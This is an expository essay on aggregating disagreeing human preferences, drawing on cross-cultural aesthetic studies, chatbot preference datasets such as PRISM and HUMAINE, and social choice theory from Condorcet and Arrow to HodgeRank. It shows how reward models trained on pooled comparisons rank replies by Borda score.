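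The low figures for melody don't prove that cultures differ. Lee and colleagues also split each country's data in half and compared the halves, and where countries agreed little, two halves of the same country generally agreed little too. Either people's judgements of short melodies are noisy, or individuals within each country have different tastes. The high figures can also hide disagreement within countries, because they compare national averages. If 60% of people in every country liked vivid colours and 40% liked muted ones, the national averages would match perfectly.

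*World Aesthetic Survey (WAS)* (Lee, Van Geert and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up described in a conference abstract, covers more of the world, with 31,288 people in 61 countries as well as the Tsimané, a small-scale society in the Bolivian rainforest. Education, social values and economic conditions best predicted how tastes varied. The usual preferences for symmetry and consonant harmonies appeared in most industrialised populations but were much weaker or absent among the Tsimané. The abstract gives no effect sizes. If the result holds up, some of the agreement between countries may come from shared exposure to music, screens and manufactured objects. Ratings from a crowd recruited online would then overstate how similar human tastes are.

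### Street views

City planners also use crowd judgments. In earlier work, people from 162 countries compared photographs of streets, and researchers trained models on the pooled answers to predict how safe or beautiful a street looks. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, tested whether pooling the answers had obscured differences between groups. They recruited 200 people each in Santiago, the Amsterdam area, Nigeria, Singapore and the San Francisco area. Participants compared 400 street images, 80 from each of five cities, on ten questions, such as which street looked safer, more beautiful, more boring or better for cycling.

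Quintana and colleagues found few differences between demographic groups, despite their paper's title. Comparing people by gender, age, income, education or ethnicity produced eight statistically significant differences, four about safety and none about beauty. No differences between demographic groups were significant in Santiago or Singapore. Some of the eight may be due to chance. For gender alone, ten questions in five places and in the combined sample make up to 60 tests, of which about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and three did. The study could also easily have missed real differences, because some groups' scores rest on as few as four comparisons per image. It didn't define terms such as safety either, so one rater may have judged safety from crime and another safety from traffic.

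Some larger gaps appeared when people judged their own city against the others, although the images carried no place names. Santiago's residents scored the other cities 0.48 standard deviations higher for beauty than their own, while Amsterdam's residents scored the others 0.29 standard deviations lower for walking. These gaps could just as well reflect differences between the cities as differences between the raters. Across the whole sample, Amsterdam had the highest median score on every positive question. If everyone shared one taste and preferred Amsterdam's streets, its residents would still rate their own city above the others, and Santiago's residents would rate theirs below.

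### Faces and landscapes, paintings and buildings

Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether disagreement about melodies came from noise or from taste. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, could separate the two for pictures because they measured both how much people agreed with one another and how consistently each person judged the same images again. People shared much of their taste in faces and natural landscapes, but their taste in paintings and architecture was far more individual. They were about equally consistent in all these domains, so the greater disagreement about paintings and architecture came from stable differences in taste rather than from careless judgments.

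According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), people of many backgrounds like symmetrical faces, and landscapes with open views and water, perhaps because faces and landscapes matter to everybody in similar ways. Art and architectural details have no such clear relevance for most people, so people have no shared reason to prefer the same ones. This explanation is a conjecture, and the Tsimané results are a reason for caution about calling a taste universal.

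Even taste in faces is only partly shared. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Martinez and colleagues in which differences between observers accounted for most of the variation in ratings of faces, of objects and of random patterns. For faces, the images themselves also accounted for some of the variation.

Agreement also depends on how varied the options are. Parraga and colleagues point out that the standard collections of rated photographs come largely from contests and photo-sharing sites, where few people upload ugly pictures. Two people who agree that a sunset looks better than a rubbish heap may disagree about which of two sunsets is better, so a study will find much more shared taste if it includes rubbish heaps as well as sunsets. Comparisons of agreement between kinds of object are most reliable when quality varies by a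 similar amount within each kind.

### Which chatbot is best?

The PRISM dataset was an early attempt to measure how raters from different backgrounds disagree about AI responses. It dates from late 2023, and newer systems have long since replaced its 21 models. The participants, all English-speaking online workers, included about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and about 900 people from elsewhere. The researchers asked them to have some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, expecting disagreement on the latter.

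Kirk and colleagues ranked language models by the preferences of all participants, then by those of separate groups. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The topic of conversation could affect the rankings as much as who the rater was. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

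Small samples can produce reversals by chance, however. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results were quite noisy, with collective preference spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. The 900 people outside the two census-matched samples come from several regions, so each region probably has only one or two hundred. Some of the regional shifts may therefore reflect who happened to take part.

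Kirk and colleagues also found that no model won over a majority of Americans. People shown the most popular model alongside three random rivals chose it about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45% doesn't establish it, because either divided tastes or a mild preference that everyone shares could produce that figure. If all raters had the same utilities, the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two options to four, would predict that a model with a utility 0.9 higher than each of its three rivals is chosen 45% of the time.

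HUMAINE, a much larger project, reduces the problem of small samples. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent every message to two anonymous models at once, and after at least three exchanges picked an overall winner or declared a tie. Petrova and colleagues recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of 22 groups.

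Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the older participants in both countries.

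Elsewhere the disagreement was milder. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner with a probability of 95.6%, so the age groups had much in common at the top of the ranking. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and where models have similar utilities, a small change in utility can move one of them several places. A shift of 2.8 places may therefore reflect a large or slight difference in taste. Older people also declared more ties (12.5%, against 9.7% in the youngest group), which suggests somewhat weaker preferences.

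The age gap might partly arise because older and younger people discussed different topics. HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues had found that older people talk to chatbots more about elections and travel. A model that gives good travel advice could rank higher among older people even if young travellers would like it just as much. To separate differences in topic from differences in preference, researchers would need to have people of different ages rate the same conversations.

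The question raters were asked also affected how much disagreement they could express. They declared a tie in 10% of judgements about the overall winner but in 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. The higher rate is little evidence that raters agree about ethics, because most people were asking for information, often about health, sport or cooking, which gave the models few chances to behave unethically.

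### Replies that all share one outlook

Raters can only express preferences among the replies they are shown. Developers usually have a language model write several candidates. If all of them take a secular view, a rater who would have preferred religious consolation picks one anyway, and the dataset doesn't show how that rater differs from the others.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided this problem by choosing the replies by hand. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four replies. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. Most prompts tested values on one of two scales that political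 scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

Each person's score on the first scale was the average of their choices, with a secular choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. The second scale worked the same way. In all five countries the scores were widely spread, with a substantial share of people in every combination of the two scales. As with websites, knowing someone's country would leave much of their preference unknown. But the scores formed a single hump centred near the balanced position, rather than two camps, so a balanced reply would be close to what many people wanted.

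Part of the spread must be noise. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each person answered only about seven on each. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-chosen replies would typically end up about 0.15 away from the middle. The survey is good evidence that people vary, but the measured spread is probably larger than the real one.

Language models varied far less. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, and in English almost all the replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. For most models and prompts, a set of four replies from one model contained no reply with a traditional or survival outlook. When the researchers asked the model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, instead of drawing four separately, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with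 a survival reply rose from 30% to 53%. In tests with an AI judge in place of the raters, models trained on the more varied replies could learn any of the four values, while models trained on PRISM's original replies barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. It also fills two gaps in PRISM:

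| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| People answering the same prompt | Usually 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

Researchers can estimate a person's taste from many of that person's answers. To measure disagreement between people, they can have many people answer the same prompt, so that differences in topic aren't mistaken for disagreement.

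### What people ask for in their own words

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) examined all 1,500 statements that PRISM's participants had written about how an AI system should behave. They sorted the statements by the values mentioned and recorded whether each person wanted the value, rejected it or had mixed feelings.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by warmth and helpfulness at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things. The percentages alone are weak evidence of that, because people were writing whatever came to mind first. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably don't want to be misled, and nobody asked for less truthfulness. As the researchers acknowledge, people may leave out qualities they take for granted.

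Rejections are better evidence of conflict, because they show people asking for opposite things:

| Value | Wanted | Mixed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Trying to influence users, or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Nearly all participants agreed that an AI system should tell the truth and should not push its opinions on them. They disagreed about whether it should seem human. Some wanted warmth and empathy, even if the empathy was fake, while others found this creepy or feared that chatbots would replace human relationships. Some regarded guardrails as protection from harm, while others regarded them as censorship. A few of these opposite preferences would no longer conflict if users could change the setting, since some people wrote that a chatbot should never sound human "unless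 otherwise asked".

The numbers also overstate how much participants agree about truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some all sides of an argument, and others facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. They would all vote for "truthfulness" on a questionnaire, but might choose different answers to a question about vaccines.

Demographic groups differed mostly in emphasis. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than women to ask for warmth and helpfulness. People with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Participants from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty. Groups that asked for a quality less often did not necessarily want its opposite. Groups came closest to conflict over guardrails, which men viewed more negatively than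 women, but the difference was significant under only one of two ways of counting mixed answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these comparisons exploratory. Two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

The same participants had also rated the importance of various qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average ratings between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Whether an AI system should reflect their values received an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The high ratings had less room to vary because many were near the top of the scale, but the contrast resembles the one that Vessel and colleagues found between landscapes and paintings. How much raters agree depends on what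 they are judging, so agreement about landscapes or factual accuracy is little reason to expect the same people to agree about paintings or guardrails.

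## What can a pooled preference mean when groups disagree?

Pooling software produces a ranking or a best setting whether or not the raters agree. Koyama and Igarashi conceded that the result is "less meaningful" when groups differ, and one could even call it meaningless. That charge combines four complaints: the result may match nobody's preference, hide a conflict, depend on who happened to answer, or contradict itself. An answer to one complaint often doesn't address the others.

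### A favourite that nobody has

Take a slider for the brightness of a photograph, running from 0 to 1. Sixty per cent of raters like 0.2 best and 40% like 0.8 best. Suppose that each rater's utility falls with the square of the distance from their favourite. The average utility of brightness x is then

−0.6(x − 0.2)² − 0.4(x − 0.8)² = −(x − 0.44)² − 0.0864.

The pooled function peaks at 0.44, which is nobody's favourite. Apart from the constant at the end, it is exactly the utility function of someone who likes 0.44 best, so you can't tell from its shape that no such person exists.

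A value of 0.44 is still the best choice if loss is the squared distance from each rater's favourite. The average loss is then 0.086, compared with 0.144 at 0.2 and 0.216 at 0.8. But 60% of the raters would vote for 0.2 over 0.44, and 0.2 is also better if utility falls in simple proportion to distance, with an average loss of 0.24 compared with 0.288 at 0.44. If people are happy only very close to their favourite, average utility peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 and is lower at 0.44. Comparisons may not distinguish these three cases, because raters who always pick the version nearer to their favourite give the same answers in each.

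Averaging people's utilities is different from averaging their favourite settings, and the two give the same result in the example only because of the squares. If half an office wants hot coffee, half wants iced coffee, and everyone likes lukewarm coffee least, averaging the favourite temperatures produces lukewarm coffee, while averaging the utilities ranks it last, as everyone in the office does.

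### A tie that hides a conflict

Suppose 100 residents rank three posters, fifty in the order A, B, C and the other fifty in the order C, B, A. The residents split 50–50 on every pair of posters, and all three get 100 points under the Borda rule, so the pooled preference is indifference.

A hundred people who didn't care would produce much the same result, as with the warm tint, and the council could then print whichever poster is cheapest. With the divided residents, however, printing A gives fifty people their favourite and fifty their least favourite, while printing B gives everybody their second choice. From the tie alone, the council can't tell how much is at stake or that B is a middle option.

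Averaging an uneven split produces a weak preference instead of a tie. Among the PRISM participants who mentioned human-like behaviour in chatbots, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings. Scoring these answers as 1, −1 and 0 gives an average of 0.24. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that people mildly approve of human-like chatbots, although few of them expressed a mild view.

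### A result that depends on who answered

Swapping the shares in the brightness slider example, so that 40% of raters like 0.2 and 60% like 0.8, moves the setting with the highest average utility from 0.44 to 0.56 and the median favourite from 0.2 to 0.8. The median is extremely sensitive near an even split. When the shares go from 51–49 to 49–51, it moves by 0.6, while the setting with the highest average utility moves by 0.012. If all the raters had favourites close to 0.5, changing who took part could not move either figure much.

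A pooled preference varies partly because of sampling error, which a larger sample reduces, and partly because of the choice of population, which sample size does not affect. Reinecke and Gajos found that website appeal peaked at a colourfulness of 6.1 for their volunteers as a whole. More Finns among the volunteers would have lowered that peak, and more Macedonians would have raised it. The right mixture depends on whose taste the website is meant to suit.

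A pooled preference depends on whose preferences are pooled, just as the average height of a crowd depends on who is in it. That doesn't make it meaningless, but if people differ, the statement "people prefer this version" is incomplete unless it specifies which people and in what proportions.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

The most serious complaint is that a crowd's preferences may contradict themselves even though no member's do. Let three equally large groups rank the posters as follows:

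- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two-thirds of the residents prefer poster A to poster B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever poster the council prints, there is another that two-thirds of the residents prefer.

Suppose the council votes between two posters, then between the winner and the remaining poster. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The poster left out of the first vote always wins, so the official who sets the agenda decides the outcome.

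Disagreement usually doesn't produce a cycle. If each voter in a large electorate picked one of the six possible rankings at random, the majorities would form a cycle about 9% of the time, and real elections with many voters seem to produce cycles much less often. A fitted scale would also hide a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model would give the three posters equal utilities and predict a 50% chance in every comparison, when the majority's actual share is 67%.

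### What Arrow proved

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid such trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits this hope. It concerns a finite group of people who each rank the same options, with ties allowed. The rankings carry no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. A rule takes everyone's rankings and compares the options on the group's behalf. Arrow's conditions, in the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), are these:

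- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
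- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow's theorem is that if there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Majority voting on pairs fails the social ordering condition, as the posters show. The Borda rule always produces a ranking, but it fails independence. In the encyclopedia's example, one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer. The first voter may have done this on purpose to help A.

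Arrow proved that no rule can meet the conditions for every possible crowd, but a rule may still work well for a particular crowd. If everyone has the same ranking, for instance, majority voting returns it. The political scientist William Riker drew a lot more from the theorem when he took it to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. The theorem also has no bearing on the other complaints. With only two options, majority voting satisfies all five conditions, but a 50–50 split can still hide a conflict, and the winner can still change with the choice of raters.

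The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow in 1954 for expecting a group to show the consistency we expect of a person. If a crowd has no wants of its own, a cycle is no more irrational than three people wanting three different things. Arrow answered that a consistent ranking keeps the outcome from depending on the path the group takes to reach it. The case of the official who sets the agenda for the posters shows why that matters, even to people who agree with Buchanan.

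The theorem also assumes that people supply only rankings. If they instead grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", ordering the options by median grade satisfies suitably reworded versions of all five conditions (given an odd number of graders). This works only if the grades mean the same thing to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a close relative of Arrow's result returns when people have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. PRISM's raters may well have differed in this way when they used their sliders. Amartya Sen proved a similar result for numerical utilities: knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people. The average in the brightness example relied on such comparisons, because it treated a loss of 0.1 as equally bad for every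 rater.

### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and cycles

Since real data may contain cycles, it would help to know how large they are. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed a method for this that later researchers call HodgeRank. For each pair of options, it starts from an average margin over the raters who compared them. One version uses the share of raters who prefer i to j minus the share who prefer j to i. Call this margin y(i, j). The method then finds the scores s that minimise

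the sum over all pairs of w(i, j) × (s(i) − s(j) − y(i, j))²,

where w(i, j) is the number of raters who compared that pair. The score differences form the consensus part of the data. What remains consists entirely of cycles.

If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C, with equally many raters for each pair, the best scores are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| | Margin | Consensus part | Cyclic part |
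|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C over A | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The consensus part ranks the options A, B, C. The cyclic part has the same strength all around the loop. The squared margins add up to 0.36. The consensus part accounts for 0.24 of this and the cyclic part for 0.12, so a third of the data is cyclic by this measure. For the three equal groups in the Condorcet cycle, the scores are all zero and all of the data is cyclic. When every rater has compared every pair, the scores put the options in the same order as the Borda rule. Unlike the ordinary Borda rule, the method can also handle data with many missing comparisons.

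Jiang and colleagues further divide the cyclic part into loops of three options and longer loops that can't be built from them. If almost all the loops are short, the ranking may still be reliable on a coarse scale. They imagine gourmets whose preferences form a loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

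They tried the method on Netflix ratings of six films, and reported that 30% of the data was cyclic when they used only which of two films a viewer rated higher. The trouble centred on *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order changed with the method of averaging. (For one of the other methods they report a cyclic share of 115%. A share above 100% is impossible under their own definition, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

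They call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and expect a ranking with a small cyclic part to be a majority consensus. In *From Social to Individuals*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) go further and treat the cycles as containing all the conflicts of interest in the data.

The two opposed groups of residents show why this is wrong. They disagree about every pair of posters, but all the margins are zero, so there are no cycles. The method averages over raters before checking for cycles, so the opposite preferences have already cancelled out. The problem doesn't depend on an exact tie. If all 100 residents rank the posters A, B, C, every margin is 1 and a ninth of the data is cyclic. (The share isn't zero because the margin of A over C can't exceed 1, however far apart the two are.) If 51 residents rank them A, B, C and 49 rank them C, B, A, every margin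 shrinks to 0.02 but the cyclic share is still a ninth, so the certificate rates the divided town as reliable as the unanimous one.

With numerical ratings, a small cyclic part doesn't even guarantee that most people prefer the winner. If 40 people give A five stars and B one, and 60 people give A two stars and B three, A wins by an average of 3.2 stars to 2.2, although most people prefer B. When everybody rates everything and the margins are average differences in rating, the cyclic part is always zero, so cycles in such margins can arise only because different people rated different pairs. Jiang and colleagues note that one person who judges by several criteria can produce cycles alone, so cycles don't prove that people disagree with each other.

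Xu and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They point out that HodgeRank's cycles don't show which users disagree, and they add a personal deviation for each rater to the model.

### The representative individual

Economic models of a whole economy often pool the preferences of millions of consumers into those of one "representative individual", whose purchases match everyone's combined. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) argues that this individual's preferences may have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Even when the representative makes the same choices as the whole population combined, it can prefer situation a to situation b while every real individual prefers b to a. Kirman credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, who built it in 1984 with only two consumers.

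This can happen because the representative is fitted to total purchases, which don't measure satisfaction. In a rough sketch, prices change in two small steps. The first leaves Ann a dollar better off and Ben a dollar worse off, and the second does the reverse. The representative is indifferent to both steps because the gains and losses cancel in the total. But the satisfaction a dollar buys depends on prices. Ann comes out ahead if she gains her dollar when it is worth a lot to her and loses one when it is worth little, and the same can be true of Ben. If both come out ahead and then lose a few cents each, they are still better off than when they started, but the representative is worse off.

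Kirman and a co-author proved in 1986 that even consumers with identical preferences and almost equal incomes can produce total demand unlike that of any rational individual. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv later found that a representative agent whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under strong restrictions on people's utility functions.

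Pooling direct comparisons offers some protection against Kirman's reversal. If everyone compares A with B and picks B, majority voting, the Borda rule and average utility all rank B above A. This can fail when different raters see different pairs. Suppose half the raters rank three photographs B, A, C and are shown only A and C, while the other half rank them C, B, A and are shown only B and C. A beats C every time, and C beats B every time. The pooled ranking is A, C, B, although every rater prefers B to A. These data contain no loop, so HodgeRank would fit them perfectly. Assigning pairs to raters at random prevents this, apart from sampling error.

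### What can be said for pooling

A pooled preference can be useful even if it describes no one in particular, because it can forecast how likely a randomly chosen rater is to prefer one option. If 60% of a population prefers the vivid version of a photograph, a rater drawn at random from that population has a 60% chance of preferring it.

Reading a pooled preference as a forecast also makes Condorcet cycles less of a problem. In the example with three groups, a random resident has a two-thirds chance of preferring A to B, the same chance of preferring B to C, and the same chance of preferring C to A. All three forecasts are correct, and they conflict only when someone tries to combine them into one ranking. The forecasts do depend on who answered, but they are sound as long as they are applied to the population that supplied the data.

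But the option a random rater is forecast to choose may not be the best one to recommend. A random rater has a 60% chance of choosing brightness 0.2 over 0.44, even though 0.44 has the higher average utility. Anyone who uses pooled scores needs to know whether they are meant to track likely choices or average utility. Which of these a trained reward model tracks is a separate question.

If the aim is a decision, a compromise may be legitimate even though nobody ranks it first. At a brightness of 0.44, the minority's loss falls from 0.36 to 0.13, while the loss for each member of the majority rises by 0.06. People often accept such compromises, for example when they choose a restaurant or set an office thermostat. This is another answer to the complaint that a pooled preference describes nobody, but it requires knowing that different people's losses are comparable and how quickly satisfaction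 falls as an option moves away from a person's favourite. If it falls quickly, a midpoint may satisfy nobody, as when lukewarm coffee is served to people who want it either hot or iced.

A compromise can't resolve a perfectly even Condorcet cycle. Each poster in the cycle is one group's first choice, another's second and the third's last, so none is a middle option. The case for a compromise also can't settle whose preferences it should take into account.

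The best answer to the charge of incoherence is that many preferences have a structure that rules cycles out. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along one line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less and less as they get further from it on either side. The encyclopedia illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge:

- Papa bear ranks the temperatures hot, warm, cold.
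- Mama bear ranks them cold, warm, hot.
- Baby bear ranks them warm, hot, cold.

Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold. Majority votes on each pair therefore give a consistent ranking of warm, then hot, then cold.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, and that the winner is the median voter's favourite. If someone proposes a hotter temperature than that, the median voter and everyone who wants a colder one form a majority against it. A colder proposal loses in the same way. With an even number of voters, ties can prevent a consistent ranking. If one voter ranks three options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A.

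Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options along a line makes the rankings in Condorcet's example single-peaked. If rankings are single-peaked, the middle of three options can't be anybody's last choice, but in Condorcet's example each option is somebody's last choice.

How far this defence applies depends on the design problem. Most people probably have single-peaked preferences over a single brightness slider. But Koyama and Igarashi's photo editor has six sliders, and the guarantee disappears with as few as two. If three raters' favourite settings form a triangle, and each rater prefers settings closer to their own favourite, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Koyama and Igarashi's repeated searches ended with similar photographs, so such cycles were probably not a serious problem in practice.

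Where preferences are single-peaked, the median is a real person's favourite, so it also avoids the complaint that a pooled preference describes nobody. In the brightness example the median is 0.2, which beats every higher setting by 60 votes to 40 and every lower one unanimously. But it isn't a compromise. The median porridge is warm only because Baby bear likes it that way, whereas nobody's favourite brightness lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the median is simply the majority's favourite, without any adjustment towards the minority's. It would still jump to 0.8 if the shares were swapped.

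None of these arguments addresses the hidden conflict. The residents who rank the posters A, B, C and those who rank them C, B, A have single-peaked preferences, with B in the middle, and every vote is still a tie. The forecast that the next resident has a 50% chance of preferring A to C is correct, but it would also be correct for a town where nobody cared. A compromise on B would be reasonable, but a council that sees only a three-way tie has no reason to look for one. To find the conflict, the council would have to keep each resident's answers together and notice that the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer B to C.

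## What does a reward model learn from raters who disagree?

A developer who trains a reward model often has only a list of prompts, each with two replies and a record of which one a rater preferred. The list doesn't show who the rater was or what else they chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context", a term that covers anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the model.

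The rater's identity is the obvious case. Instructions are another: a company may ask one team to pick the more helpful reply and another team to pick the less harmful one, then merge the answers. Even carelessness fits the definition, as a passing influence that nobody recorded. In symbols, the utility u(a, z) depends on the option a and on the context z, but the data reveal only

p(a, b) = the share of contexts z in which u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z),

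with ties counting as half. From these shares, training has to produce one score per option, with no z in it.

### A grant that most students don't need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which replies they find helpful. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, government aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so training steers the chatbot away from the subject, and the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

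Suppose 20% of students gain 10 units of utility from hearing about the grant and 80% lose 1. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the company cares about average utility. But only 20% of students choose the reply that mentions it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives that reply a score of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, relative to the reply that leaves the grant out, so the fitted reward difference has the opposite sign to the average effect.

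Further training can magnify the gap. In the idealised formula that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives for this stage, the final probability of a reply is proportional to

original probability × exp(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. At β = 1, the odds of mentioning the grant fall to a quarter of what they were. At β = 3, they fall to one sixty-fourth.

These figures assume that every student always picks the reply that is better for them. If students err at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula implies, about 27% of the richer students choose the grant reply by mistake. The share of all students choosing it rises to 42%, and the fitted difference shrinks to −0.34, which is still negative. Making the grant ten times as valuable would barely change this, because the low-income students already choose the grant reply almost every time.

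### Why the scores follow the Borda score

With two options, the reward model simply sides with the majority. With more options, it ranks them by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the average rate at which it wins its comparisons against the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores û put the options in exactly this order, on three assumptions:

- Every pair of options comes up equally often.
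- The data are unlimited, so the shares p(a, b) are exact.
- The model can give each option any score, whatever scores it gives the others.

The proof starts from the training penalty. At the minimum, a small change in the score of any option a makes no difference to the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

the sum over all other options c of [σ(û(a) − û(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0,

where σ is the logistic function. The first term in the brackets is the win rate that the model predicts for a against c, and the second is the real one. So for every option, the predicted wins add up to the real wins.

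Now suppose that a has a higher fitted score than b. The model then predicts that a does better than b against every third option, and that a wins more than half of its comparisons with b. The predicted total is therefore higher for a, and so is the real total, which means that a has the higher Borda score. If the two fitted scores are equal, the totals are equal too. (When one option wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Developers can add a small penalty on large scores to keep it finite, and the order stays the same.)

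*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation for win totals to Zermelo's work on tournaments, which is much older than AI training. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the equation implies when raters want different things. The proof doesn't require any rater to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the result holds for any mixture of raters.

### A third option can decide between two others

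Suppose three raters rank three replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so its Borda score, which is its average win rate against the other replies, is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its score is 0.7. C's score is 0.2. The reward model ranks replies by Borda score, so it puts B first, although most raters prefer A to B.

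The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They reproduce each reply's total but get every individual comparison wrong:

| Comparison | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Without C, A wins with a score 0.41 higher than B's. The Borda rule shows the same failure of independence in elections, but in AI training the result also depends on how often each reply comes up, which someone has to decide. If a developer draws both replies in each comparison at random from a pool in which A and B are equally common, B comes out ahead only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

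Language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. If the pool holds four versions of A, four of B and one of C, A wins, but B would win if the pool held one version of each. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others. The developer still has to decide when two replies count as similar.

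Some developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the model. This applies a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, it puts A first. Reducing the data this way can therefore change which reply the chatbot learns to give.

B's victory is not obviously a mistake, because nobody ranks B last, while two of the five raters rank A last. The Borda rule tends to favour replies that are acceptable to many people over divisive ones. Some people consider this a virtue, while others think it leads to bland replies. The influence of C's frequency is harder to defend, since how often a language model wrote C has nothing to do with what anyone wants.

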